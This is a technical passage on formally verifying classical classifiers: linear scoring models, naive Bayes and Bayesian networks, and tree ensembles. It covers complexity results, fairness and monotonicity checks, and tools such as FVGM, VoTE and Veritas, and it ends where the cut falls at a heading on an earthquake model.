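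Continuous features also remove the difficulty. To compare classifiers A and B, a program can find the lowest score that B gives to any input that A accepts, then swap their roles. If either score is below zero, the classifiers disagree. Each search is a *linear programming* problem, which means minimising a linear expression subject to linear conditions, and known methods solve such problems in polynomial time. The conditions can also exclude impossible inputs, such as an applicant whose savings exceed their total assets. The difficulty can return if the model also has yes/no features.

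Treating yes/no features as continuous can simplify the comparison of two classifiers, but the program may then report a disagreement between classifiers that agree on every real input. If the lender's four features could take any value from 0 to 1, someone with all of the 9-point feature and half of the 5-point one would score 11.5. That person would pass at a mark of 11 and fail at 12, but no such applicant exists. The check is sound but not complete, because a finding of agreement is reliable while any disagreement has to be confirmed on real inputs.

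*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) calls a model unfair to individuals if it gives two valid inputs that are close to each other different labels or very different outputs. Its verifiers for linear classifiers work on relaxed versions of the problem. They are sound but not complete, so they never certify an unfair model but may fail to certify a fair one. If the lender only wants to limit the difference in *score* between inputs that differ by at most r on each continuous feature, the largest possible difference is r times the sum of the absolute coefficients, as long as each feature's range is at least r wide. For w = (3, −2), that is 5r.

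The step from one linear condition to two also explains why linear models become harder to analyze when combined. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that several questions, such as the smallest number of features that would have to change to flip a decision, can be answered quickly for one linear model but become computationally hard when two vote together.

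### One applicant or every applicant

A question about one applicant can be much easier than the same question about all of them. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares *local* questions, about the decision on a given input, with *global* questions, about the decisions on every input. Its main results are for yes/no features.

An applicant who has all four of the lender's features scores 24, and the pass mark is 12. A set of those features guarantees approval if its own points add up to at least 12, because the worst case is that the applicant loses all the others. To find the smallest such set, a program adds features from most points to fewest until the total reaches the pass mark. Here it takes the 9-point and 7-point features and stops at 16. The same method works for any linear classifier if the program ranks the features by how much the score would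 fall if each took its worst value.

The global question is which features are enough to fix the decision for *every* applicant. Bassan and colleagues show that this is hard to answer for linear models by adding one small feature to a subset-sum problem. Suppose the lender adds a fifth feature worth half a point and sets the mark at 11.25. Applicants with the new feature need at least 10.75 points from the other four, and applicants without it need 11.25. Nobody can score 11 from those four, so they fix every decision. If the mark is 12.25, however, someone with the 3-point and 9-point features passes with the extra half point and fails without it. Checking whether the fifth feature ever matters therefore requires checking whether any subset of the others adds up to the right total, which is the subset-sum problem.

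The fifth feature could be an applicant's sex. If its coefficient is zero, changing the recorded sex alone never changes a decision, but a non-zero coefficient does not prove that it ever does. An auditor can check an individual complaint by changing the recorded sex and recalculating the score, which takes one addition. Deciding whether the change would leave every possible applicant's decision the same is coNP-complete. The hardness proof relies on a tiny coefficient for sex and large gaps between the scores that the other features can produce. If sex is worth several points and many other features are worth a few points each, some combination will usually fall close enough to the pass mark for sex to change the decision, and a search should find it quickly.

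Bassan and colleagues find almost the reverse pattern for trees:

| Question | Linear, one applicant | Linear, every applicant | Tree, one applicant | Tree, every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are these features enough to fix the decision? | fast | hard | fast | fast |
| How small can a sufficient set be? | fast | hard | hard | fast |
| Is this feature absent from every minimal sufficient set? | hard | hard | hard | fast |

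"Fast" means polynomial time, and "hard" means NP-complete or coNP-complete. Trees do well on the global questions because a program can compare all pairs of leaves, and because every classifier has exactly one minimal set of features that fixes all its decisions. That set contains every feature that can flip at least one decision on its own. A single decision, however, can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets. If approval takes any 10 of 20 equal points, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 such sets.

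These results undermine the idea that a short list of coefficients must be easier to check than a tree, but they depend on a demanding definition. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls the global criterion extremely strict, because it allows a feature to be left out only if it never affects any decision. The resulting set often includes nearly every feature and gives the reader little information. The paper also studies a looser version, in which the chosen features must determine the decision with a certain average probability. That version requires an assumption about how common different inputs are.

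### Counting the accepted inputs

Many fairness requirements concern rates, such as the shares of women and men a lender approves. The simplest way to calculate such a rate is to treat every combination of yes/no features as equally common and count how many the classifier accepts. The lender's scoring sheet accepts 9 of the 16 combinations at a pass mark of 12, and 7 at a pass mark of 13.

Computing this count exactly is *#P-complete* ("sharp-P complete"), meaning it is among the hardest problems in a class that asks how many solutions exist. It is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and experts believe it is much harder. The count is easy for a decision tree, because a program can add up the number of inputs in each leaf box. Jin, Park and Saha (2026), in *Faster Deterministic Approximation for Counting Knapsack*, study the equivalent problem of counting how many selections of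 items fit into a knapsack with a weight limit. An applicant's points correspond to the weights of the chosen items, so applicants below the pass mark correspond to selections that fit. Subtracting their number from the total gives the number of approvals. If a feature has negative points, swapping "yes" and "no" for that feature and adjusting the pass mark gives an equivalent problem with positive points.

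When the weights are small, dynamic programming again gives an exact answer. Let sᵢ(j) be the number of combinations of the first i features that score at most j. Each combination either leaves out feature i or includes it and adds wᵢ points to the score, so sᵢ(j) = sᵢ₋₁(j) + sᵢ₋₁(j − wᵢ). To count the applicants who score at most 11 on the lender's sheet, a program takes the six combinations of the first three features that score at most 11 and adds the one that scores at most 2, since it can also include the 9-point feature without exceeding 11. The total is seven refusals, which matches the nine approvals out of 16.

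For large weights, there are fast approximations with guaranteed accuracy. They store only the points where the count of combinations has grown by a factor of 1 + ε, where ε is the permitted relative error, instead of the count for every possible total. Because n features have at most 2ⁿ combinations, there are few such points. For 60 features and an error of 1%, about 4,200 entries describe a complete set of counts, however large the weights are. Errors build up as the program combines features, so a working algorithm uses finer steps, but the table stays manageable.

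Morris and Sinclair published the first polynomial-time algorithm in 1999. It took random walks through the possible selections, and its running time grew slightly faster than n⁴·⁵. *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010) gave the same kind of guarantee without randomness. Jin and colleagues' method is also deterministic. Its time grows roughly as n²·⁴/ε¹·⁴, compared with n¹·⁵/ε² for the best randomised method. Halving the error ε therefore multiplies the time of Jin and colleagues' method by about 2.6, which makes quite precise rates practical to compute.

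An approximate count still cannot replace the exact checks. If two classifiers with 60 yes/no features disagree on 1,000 of the 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs, estimates accurate to 1% will not reveal the disagreement. Approximate counts are suitable for requirements that allow some tolerance, as most requirements on fairness rates do.

### Approval rates in a real population

Real applicants aren't spread evenly across all combinations of features, so calculating a fairness rate also requires a description of the population. In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews (2016) prove or disprove that a program is fair with respect to a given population model. Such a proof covers every input the population model allows, but the same classifier may be unfair for a different population.

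Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022) give a health insurance example in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*. They generated 1,000 artificial people and trained a linear classifier that accepts anyone for whom 9.37 × income + 9.75 × fitness − 0.34 × age group is at least 9.4, where the age group is 1 for people aged 40 or over and 0 otherwise. The penalty for age is less than 4% of the score an applicant needs, yet the classifier accepts 86% of the younger group and only 24% of the older one. Nobody could predict this 62-percentage-point gap from the coefficients alone, because it also depends on how income and fitness differ between the age groups.

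Their tool, FVGM, calculates such rates by dynamic programming, using probabilities instead of counts. In a smaller example, a classifier gives one point each for features P, Q and R, subtracts one for S, and accepts at two or more points. P is the protected feature. If Q, R and S occur independently in 40%, 50% and 30% of people, the classifier accepts 55% of people with P and 14% of people without it. If Q is instead correlated with P, occurring in 60% of people with P and 30% of people without it, the rates become 65% and about 11%, although the coefficients are the same.

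FVGM represents correlations among features with a Bayesian network, which makes it much more accurate. Ghosh and colleagues tested it on artificial populations for which they could calculate the true ratio of the lowest group acceptance rate to the highest. For classifiers with five features, the true ratio averaged 0.089 and FVGM's estimate was 0.094. Three earlier tools that did not model these correlations gave estimates of at least 0.233, making the classifiers look much fairer than they were. FVGM also completed all 100 tests on real datasets. FairSquare, which turns the problem into logical formulas for a constraint solver, completed at most five within its limit of 900 seconds per test.

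Because FVGM includes correlations, its running time can double with each feature in the network. Before it can begin, it also has to convert the classifier by sorting continuous features into at most ten bins and turning the coefficients into whole numbers. It then compares the converted classifier with the original on a sample of data. The calculation is exact for the converted classifier and the fitted network, but the comparison on the sample is the only evidence that the result holds for the original.

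Testing a sample can be a serious alternative to working through the coefficients when the question is about a rate. VeriFair, the tool in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), draws artificial people from a population model and runs the classifier on them until it can give an answer with a very small chance of error, which was set to at most one in ten billion in a comparison with FairSquare on 39 problems. Sampling suits rates because a single applicant hardly affects them, though it can easily miss the one applicant who breaks a strict rule. VeriFair also completed more than 90 of Ghosh and colleagues' 100 tests. This way of estimating a rate works even when nobody outside the company can see the coefficients.

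## Can a model that computes explicit probabilities be checked exhaustively?

A naive Bayes classifier multiplies probabilities instead of adding up points, but with two labels it draws the same kind of boundary as a linear classifier. Dividing its product for "yes" by its product for "no" gives the *odds* of yes. The classifier starts from the prior odds, which describe a case before anyone looks at its features. Each feature then multiplies the odds by a ratio: how common the observed value is among yes cases, divided by how common it is among no cases. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

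log odds = log prior odds + log ratio for feature 1 + log ratio for feature 2 + …

Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call each log ratio the weight of that piece of evidence. To write the sum as a linear classifier, give every feature value an indicator, which is 1 if the case has that value and 0 otherwise, and use the weight as its coefficient. The checks on coefficients then apply, and so do their hard cases. (Software libraries fill in the probability tables differently, so the check has to use the fitted numbers.)

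A zero in a probability table has no logarithm, but Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, note that replacing zeros with small enough numbers leaves every decision unchanged. Measurements, however, are an exception, because a classifier that fits a bell curve to blood pressure, for example, usually has a curved decision boundary.

### Three tests, one of which never matters

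Suppose one patient in five has a disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, and a clinic uses three tests:

| Test | Positive among the ill | Positive among the healthy | Ratio if positive | Ratio if negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 4 | 1/4 |
| B | 75% | 25% | 3 | 1/3 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 2 | 4/7 |

The classifier answers "yes" if the final odds are above 1. With all three tests positive they are 1/4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 6. There are eight possible patterns:

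| A | B | C | Odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 6 | yes |
| + | + | − | 1.71 | yes |
| + | − | + | 0.67 | no |
| + | − | − | 0.19 | no |
| − | + | + | 0.38 | no |
| − | + | − | 0.11 | no |
| − | − | + | 0.04 | no |
| − | − | − | 0.01 | no |

Only patients who test positive on both A and B get a "yes", so test C never changes the decision. This is hard to see from the probability tables, where a positive C doubles the odds, or from the linear form, 2.77A + 2.20B + 1.25C − 4.43, where C's coefficient is more than half of B's. C can change the decision only if the odds after A and B lie between 1/2 and 7/4, and none of the four possible values (3, 1/3, 3/16 and 1/48) falls in that range.

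C would matter in a clinic where one patient in three is ill. With prior odds of 1 to 2, a patient with a positive A and a negative B has odds of 2 to 3 before C is considered, so the result of C determines the decision. The eight decisions stay the same for any prior probability between about 12.7% and 27.3%.

Chan and Darwiche use the term "equivalence interval" for the range over which a probability can vary without changing any of a classifier's decisions. In their example, a classifier uses the results of three pregnancy tests and answers "yes" when the probability of pregnancy is at least 90%. The prior probability is 87%, but any value from 68.4% to just under 97% would produce the same decisions. Improving the urine test to cut false negatives from 27% to 10% and false positives from 10.7% to 5% would also leave the decision unchanged for every set of results.

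### When features depend on one another

A general Bayesian network drops the independence assumption of naive Bayes by giving each variable a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it.

Suppose a contaminated sample can turn both A and B positive. Among the ill, B is still positive in 75% of cases, whatever the result of A. Among the healthy, B is positive for 90% of those who are positive on A and for 8.75% of the rest. This still averages 25% over all healthy people, so B looks as accurate as before. Leaving C aside, naive Bayes outputs "yes" only if A and B are both positive, whereas the network outputs "yes" only if A is positive and B is negative. In the network, a positive A brings the odds of illness to 1. A positive B then multiplies them by 0.75/0.90, giving 0.83, while a negative B multiplies them by 0.25/0.10, giving 2.5.

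A positive B counts against the disease when A is positive and in favour of it when A is negative, so B no longer has a fixed coefficient. Chubarian and Turán show that if each feature depends on at most one other feature besides the label, the score is a sum that also contains products of two features.

If every variable except the label is observed, a program can compute any single answer quickly. Many networks contain hidden variables, such as whether the sample was contaminated. The program then has to add up the products for all combinations of hidden values, and 40 hidden yes/no variables have about 1.1 × 10¹² combinations. Shortcuts often help, but Cooper proved in 1990 that the general problem is NP-hard.

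A network that encodes a logical formula shows why. Some of its variables are fair coin flips, and the tables for the rest contain only zeros and ones, which compute whether the formula is true. The probability of "true" is the fraction of coin-flip combinations that satisfy the formula. A program that could always compute this probability quickly could also quickly count the solutions of any formula. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proves that such counting is intractable even for very restricted formulas, and that for most of them an approximate count is intractable too. The fast approximate counts for linear classifiers therefore have no general equivalent for these networks.

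The difficulty depends on how densely the variables are linked. *Treewidth* measures how far a network is from a simple tree. When it is small, a program can deal with the hidden variables a few at a time. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag note in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that computing an answer then takes time proportional to the network's size. They also prove, under a standard assumption about how hard logical puzzles are, that no method can be efficient on arbitrary networks unless treewidth is small.

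### Checking that more evidence never lowers the answer

Checking a requirement on every input can be harder still. Van der Gaag, Bodlaender and Feelders (2004), in *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks*, study the requirement that more severe findings never lead to a less severe diagnosis. The complexity classes involved differ in the kind of question they ask:

| Class | Kind of question | Example in a Bayesian network |
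|---|---|---|
| NP | Is there a solution? Any proposed solution is quick to confirm. | Can this result occur at all? |
| #P | How many solutions are there? | What exactly is its probability? |
| PP | Are more than half of all combinations solutions? | Is its probability above 50%? |
| coNP | Is there no counterexample? Any proposed counterexample is quick to confirm. | Is a polytree monotone? |
| coNP^PP | Is there no counterexample, when confirming even one means answering PP questions? | Is a general network monotone? |

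A *polytree* is a network with at most one path between any two variables. Computing a single answer is easy in a polytree, but van der Gaag and colleagues prove that checking monotonicity is still coNP-complete. For general networks, it is coNP^PP-complete. There are too many pairs of inputs to compare in a general network, and the calculation for each input can also be hard.

The requirement must also specify whether it applies to the probabilities or to the reported diagnosis, because a network can meet one version and fail the other. Suppose a disease has three stages, and a network gives them probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40% for one set of findings and 0%, 55% and 45% for a worse set. The probability of stage 2 or above rises, as does that of stage 3, but the most likely stage, which the network reports as its diagnosis, falls from 3 to 2.

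Van der Gaag and colleagues offer an approximate algorithm that works out whether each variable raises or lowers the others. If it reports that a network is monotone, the report is correct, but it may be unable to decide, though it decides more cases when given more time. On a real cancer network, it helped to expose a violation of a property the network should have had. Rietbergen, van der Gaag and Bodlaender (2014), in *Provisional propagation for verifying monotonicity of Bayesian networks*, later proposed a tailored algorithm that can substantially reduce the running time. They warn that violations can enter a network despite careful engineering.

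### Turning the tables into a decision diagram

Chan and Darwiche take a different route. They convert a naive Bayes classifier into an *ordered decision diagram*, which resembles a decision tree that tests the features in a fixed order, except that branches can merge again. For the three medical tests, the conversion works as follows:

1. Put the tests in order, here A, B, C, and start with the prior odds of 1/4.
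2. Branch on A. The odds become 1 if it is positive and 1/16 if it is negative. Each branch now leads to a smaller naive Bayes classifier, which uses only B and C and has the new odds as its prior.
3. Branch on B in the same way. This gives four routes, with odds of 3, 1/3, 3/16 and 1/48.
4. Merge routes that lead to the same decisions on everything still to come. The classifiers at the ends of these routes differ only in their prior odds, so the program just has to check whether those odds fall in the same equivalence interval. Odds of 1/3, 3/16 and 1/48 are all below 1/2, where the answer is "no" whatever C shows, so these three routes share one node.
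5. Remove any node whose branches all lead to the same place.

The program finds the intervals by working backwards from the final "yes" and "no". In this case, the finished diagram has only two tests. If A is negative, the answer is "no". Otherwise, the answer depends on B. C no longer appears in the diagram, which proves that it never affects the answer.

Merging limits the diagram's size. With n yes/no features, there are at most 2ᵏ routes after the first k. The remaining features have 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations, and the classification of each combination switches from "no" to "yes" only once as the prior odds rise. The routes can therefore lead to at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 different classifiers. The smaller of the two limits applies at each level, so the diagram is widest in the middle and its size grows roughly as 2ⁿᐟ². For 50 features, that is tens of millions of nodes, compared with about 10¹⁵ inputs.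 Chan and Darwiche consider 50 features manageable in practice.

Diagrams for real data are often much smaller than the limit. Chan and Darwiche trained classifiers on public datasets and reported the smallest diagram they found for each:

| Dataset | Features | Possible inputs | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in Congress | 16 | 65,536 | 396 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 9,644 |
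| Chess endgames | 36 | 10¹¹ | 59,905 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 10¹⁴ | 43,638 |

Building a diagram of about 60,000 nodes took less than five seconds. The mushroom diagram is small because many entries in its tables are 0 or 1. The worst feature order tried gave a diagram at most about twice as large as the best.

### What a diagram makes easy to check

Many checks take time proportional to the diagram's size. To count the inputs that get a "yes", a program works backward from the end, adding the counts from each node's branches. To check that nobody gets a "yes" without a positive A, it removes the branches for a positive A and sees whether "yes" is still reachable. It can also compare two classifiers whose diagrams use the same feature order, which shows whether rounding the probabilities, adding a test or retraining on more data changes any decision.

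Naive Bayes with yes/no features is a linear classifier, so the knapsack-counting method that Jin and colleagues published in 2026 applies to it directly. An approximate count therefore doesn't require a diagram.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, examine a classifier that predicts a member of Congress's party from 16 votes. It is right 91% of the time, and their diagram for it has 630 nodes. The classifier labels 32,256 of the 65,536 possible voting records Republican. They also list every minimal set of votes that is enough to fix a decision. There are 506 such sets, and even the smallest contain nine votes, so no short rule is enough to explain any decision. (With only 16 votes, a program could also simply run every input. The diagram becomes necessary for something like the mushroom data.)

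Checking monotonicity takes longer, with up to the square of the diagram's size in steps, but that is still at most about 400,000 steps for 630 nodes. The voting classifier fails this check, which is not a fault because there is no reason for every "yes" vote to point towards the same party. A naive Bayes classifier is monotone if all its coefficients have the right sign, so this check is more useful for networks whose features depend on one another.

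*Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) applies the approach to classifiers for medical diagnosis and educational assessment. In *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, Stępka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024) compile a network and encode it in yes/no logic so that a constraint solver can search for violations. Their tool checks whether the network is monotonic in a chosen feature and whether it satisfies if-then rules, which require a certain label whenever certain features have given values.

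### Where the diagrams grow too large

All these methods require building the diagram or formula first, and that can fail. Shih and colleagues prove that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, a close relative of subset-sum. Each number becomes a feature that adds its value to the log odds if present and subtracts it if absent. The log odds are then zero whenever the present and absent features form an equal split. If an equal split exists, fewer than half of all inputs have log odds above zero, and otherwise exactly half do. Counting those inputs is easy with a finished diagram, so building the diagram must be the hard step.

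Better compilers cannot remove this obstacle entirely. Chubarian and Turán cite a proof that for some naive Bayes classifiers, every exact diagram of this kind is enormous, whatever the order of the features. Chan and Darwiche's limit on diagram size is about 10¹⁵ nodes for 100 yes/no features. The limit is higher for networks with hidden variables. When these variables form a tree between the label and the features, Shih and colleagues' limit grows as 2³ⁿᐟ⁴ for n features. At 50 features, that is about 2 × 10¹¹ nodes, compared with tens of millions under Chan and Darwiche's limit.

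Chubarian and Turán propose smaller diagrams that may disagree with the classifier on a chosen share of cases, such as 1%. Their size grows only polynomially, both for naive Bayes and for networks in which each feature depends on at most one other. Like an approximate count, such a diagram is accurate enough to estimate an approval rate but cannot prove that something never happens. The share is also calculated from the probability the network assigns to each input, and the inputs on which the diagram is wrong may be more common in the real population.

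### When the program only estimates the probabilities

If exact calculation takes too long, a program may estimate the probability, often by drawing random samples. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a post from the machine-learning research group Princeton LIPS, points out that some models probably allow efficient sampling but no efficient exact calculation. For these models, sampling may be the only practical way to get an answer.

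Approximating the probability can change the decision. In the three-test example, a patient with positive A and B and a negative C has odds of 12/7, or a probability of about 63%. If a program estimated this from 100 independent samples, about one run in 200 would give 50% or less and turn the "yes" into a "no". A proof about the tables would not rule this out, because it concerns the exact probability. The model's behaviour then also depends on the approximation method, the number of samples and the random seed. Deterministic methods return the same estimate every time, but it may still be on the wrong side of the threshold, so a checker has to analyse the approximate calculation itself. A developer cannot count on a fast approximation with guaranteed accuracy for every network, because Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating these probabilities is also NP-hard.

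A developer who has managed to compile an exact diagram can avoid the problem by deploying the diagram in place of the network.

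## What happens when trees are combined or grow large?

Many tree-based models are *tree ensembles*, which combine the outputs of many trees because a single large tree tends to fit its training data too closely. A random forest trains each tree on a different random part of the data and takes a vote or an average. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up their scores. Each tree still divides the inputs into leaf boxes, but the decision depends on which leaf an input reaches in every tree. If m trees have L leaves each, there are up to Lᵐ combinations of leaves. For 25 trees of depth 20, that is up to 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

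Many of these combinations are impossible. Suppose the lender uses three small trees that add up points, and approves anyone with a total above zero:

- Tree 1 gives 2 points for an income above 60, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 1 point for an income up to 40, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives 1 point for a debt ratio up to 0.4, and −2 otherwise.

Three trees with two leaves each have eight combinations, but no income is both above 60 and at most 40, which rules out two of them. The other six cover every applicant:

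| Income | Trees 1 and 2 | Total if debt ratio is up to 0.4 | Total if debt ratio is above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 40 | −1 + 1 | 1 (approve) | −2 (refuse) |
| above 40, up to 60 | −1 − 1 | −1 (refuse) | −4 (refuse) |
| above 60 | 2 − 1 | 2 (approve) | −1 (refuse) |

The ensemble never approves anyone with a debt ratio above 0.4. It fails the requirement that more income never turns approval into refusal, since an applicant with a low debt ratio gets a loan at an income of 35 but not at 50. Tree 2 causes this fault, but nobody could find it by inspecting tree 2 alone. If both income thresholds were at 60, tree 1's rise of three points would outweigh tree 2's fall of two, and the ensemble would meet the requirement.

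The number of features limits how many combinations are possible. With k thresholds on each of d features, there are at most (k + 1)ᵈ boxes, however many trees use those thresholds. Four features with 570 thresholds each give about 10¹¹ boxes. With 784 features, even one threshold on each allows 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

### Why one tree is easy and an ensemble is hard

Checking whether a small change to an input can flip the decision takes one pass over a single tree, but Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that it is NP-complete for tree ensembles.

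Verifying a combination of trees can be hard even when each tree is trivial to read. A tree with four leaves can test a condition such as "employed, or a homeowner, or has savings", and output 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Given m such conditions, the outputs of the m trees add up to m only if the input satisfies every condition. Deciding whether such an input exists is a standard NP-complete problem. As with rule sets and subset-sum, this is a worst-case result, and real ensembles may be much easier to verify.

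### Listing the possible combinations

VoTE, a tool by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, goes through the possible combinations of leaves one by one. It picks a leaf in the first tree, follows the second tree within that leaf's box, and continues through the remaining trees. Whenever the box becomes empty, VoTE drops every combination that starts the same way. At each split it tries the smaller part first, since smaller parts tend to become empty sooner. On images of handwritten digits, trying the smaller part first made VoTE roughly 3 to 12 times faster than always going left or always going right.

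Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE in 2019 on models that predict from six measurements whether two vehicles will collide. For a random forest of 25 trees with depths of up to 20, VoTE took 42 minutes to check the areas around 3,000 test cases. The forest classified 94.5% of these cases correctly, but only 29.6% kept the correct answer when every measurement could shift by up to 0.05, on scales mostly running from 0 to 1. Checking a forest of 20 such trees took about six minutes, so adding five trees made the check nearly seven times slower. Training on noisy data produced fuller trees, and checking 25 of them took almost 15 hours.

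Adding features caused more difficulty than adding trees. On digit images, which have 784 pixels, VoTE could list every combination for four trees of depth 10 but had not finished with five after 72 hours. With so many pixels available, the trees rarely test the same ones, so few combinations conflict. VoTE could handle larger ensembles when the researchers limited noise to one 5 × 5 patch of pixels at a time. It then checked 300 boosted trees of depth 5 in 26 minutes, but the result does not cover noise spread across the whole image.

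VoTE also has a shortcut that adds up the highest output of each tree without checking whether the leaves are compatible. For the lender's applicants with debt ratios above 0.4, this gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the shortcut cannot rule out an approval, although the table shows none. The shortcut is sound but not complete. In a fraction of a second, it proved that the random forests' probabilities stay between 0 and 1, but it was too coarse for the boosted trees. VoTE then had to list their combinations, which took up to two and a half hours for the collision models and was not feasible for the digits.

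### Bounds that tighten with time

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents Veritas, a tool that starts with a similar bound and gradually improves it. Veritas searches for the highest score that any input in a stated set can get. It builds combinations of leaves one tree at a time. For each partial combination, it adds the points from the leaves chosen so far to the points from the highest-scoring compatible leaf in each remaining tree. No completion of that combination can exceed this total. Veritas always extends the partial combination with the highest total.

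For the lender's applicants with high debt ratios, the initial upper bound on the total is 1. If Veritas chooses the 2-point leaf in tree 1, income must be above 60, so tree 2 must give −1 and the bound falls to 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. If it chooses the other leaf, the total is at most −1 + 1 − 2 = −2. Both bounds are below zero, which proves the requirement before Veritas has chosen a leaf in the other two trees.

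Veritas also looks for actual inputs with high scores. It gives less weight to the optimistic estimate for the remaining trees, so it completes some combinations early. The best score it has found is a lower bound on the true maximum. Even if the search runs out of time, an upper bound below the approval threshold proves that nobody gets approved. If the lower bound is above the threshold, the input that produced it is a counterexample. If the threshold lies between the two bounds, the question remains open.

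Devos and colleagues tested this on ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths from 3 to 8. They ran 2,160 random tasks per dataset, with a limit of 30 seconds each. On three of four datasets, the gap between the bounds was at most half the upper bound in more than 95% of tasks. On the fourth, a physics dataset, the figure was 69%. A gap of half the upper bound still leaves many requirements undecided, but an earlier method, MERGE, got the gap that small in at most 11% of tasks on the first three datasets.

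Veritas can also compare pairs of inputs. For a fairness check, it searches for two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, and whose scores differ as much as possible. The same kind of search can expose odd behaviour that nobody thought to rule out. In a model with 100 trees of depth 10 that predicts YouTube views, adding the words "album", "video" and "remix" to a description containing "epic" and "challenge" raised the prediction almost 100,000-fold.

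### Training trees that do not interfere

Developers can also train ensembles that avoid the difficulty. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) build on the observation that trees interfere with one another when they have nearby thresholds on the same feature.

Suppose three trees all vote for the same class on an input where one feature has the value 11, and this value can change by up to 2. The first tree changes its vote if the value falls to 10 or below, the second changes its vote if the value rises above 12, and the third never changes its vote. No single value can flip both of the first two trees, so the majority vote stays the same. A program that checked each tree separately would count two lost votes and wrongly report that the majority could change.

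In a *large-spread* ensemble, thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change allowed. Changing a feature by at most k can then cross thresholds in only one tree, so changes that flip different trees never conflict. For each tree, the program finds the smallest change that flips its vote. It sorts these changes by size, takes just enough of the smallest to overturn the majority, and checks whether together they stay within k.

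This takes O(N + m log m) time, where N is the total number of nodes in the ensemble and m is the number of trees, because the program visits each node once and then sorts m numbers. An ensemble of 101 trees of depth 6 has at most 12,827 nodes but up to about 10¹⁸² combinations of leaves. Calzavara and colleagues checked such an ensemble on a full test set of digit images in 129 seconds. SILVA, a tool for ordinary ensembles, took four hours on a random forest of the same size and left 190 images undecided.

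The restriction cost at most three percentage points of accuracy in 18 of 24 comparisons with ordinary forests. The losses were largest for the bigger ensembles, especially when k was large. These are the results for 101 trees at the largest k tested on each dataset:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust and correct, ordinary | Robust and correct, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
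| Digits | 99% | 99% | about 67% | 94% |
| Clothing images | 96% | 92% | about 51% | 89% |
| Malware | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Calzavara and colleagues consider the loss acceptable. That is reasonable for the images, where the large-spread ensembles are also much more robust. It is less reasonable for the malware detector, whose error rate rises from 2% to 12%. The malware ensemble of this size lost at least nine points even at the smallest k.

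Boosted trees need a different method because they add up scores instead of voting, so some trees affect the result more than others. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that large-spread boosted trees are still easy to check if every feature can change by up to k. The program picks the most damaging leaf that these changes can reach in each tree and adds up the effects, which takes time proportional to N.

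The problem becomes NP-hard again if the features share a limit on their total change. The proof uses subset-sum, which the lender's points from earlier can illustrate. Suppose four trees, each with its own feature, add 3, 5, 7 and 9 points once their features pass 3, 5, 7 and 9 respectively. All four features start at 0.2. If the changes can total at most 12, the score can reach 12, for example through the first and last trees. If the limit and the target are both 11, the score cannot reach the target because no subset of the four numbers adds up to 11. Spreading out the thresholds doesn't make the problem easier, since each tree already uses a different feature.

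### Sensitivity and fairness in recent work

Recent research has extended these methods to *sensitivity*, meaning whether a small change in a few chosen features can flip a decision. If the chosen feature is sex or race, this tests fairness to individuals. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, reports that a framework Varshney and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, handles ensembles of 800 trees. The framework combines a constraint solver with integer programming, a method of optimising over whole-number variables. It can also use the training data to keep the search close to realistic inputs. This makes the counterexamples more relevant, but a proof restricted in this way does not cover unusual inputs.

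The number of trees only roughly predicts how hard an ensemble is to verify. In the digit tests with noise limited to small patches, VoTE took longer to check a random forest of 25 depth-15 trees than 300 depth-5 boosted trees.

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) counts the regions of the input space where a small change can flip the decision, instead of only checking whether any exist. Its tool, XCount, uses algebraic decision diagrams, which resemble the diagrams for Bayesian classifiers but end in numbers instead of labels. XCount splits the problem into smaller parts to keep the diagrams manageable. The count helps to distinguish a model with one faulty region from a model with faults almost everywhere. Like the counts for linear classifiers, however, it does not measure how many real people fall into the faulty regions.

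### Checking an earthquake model

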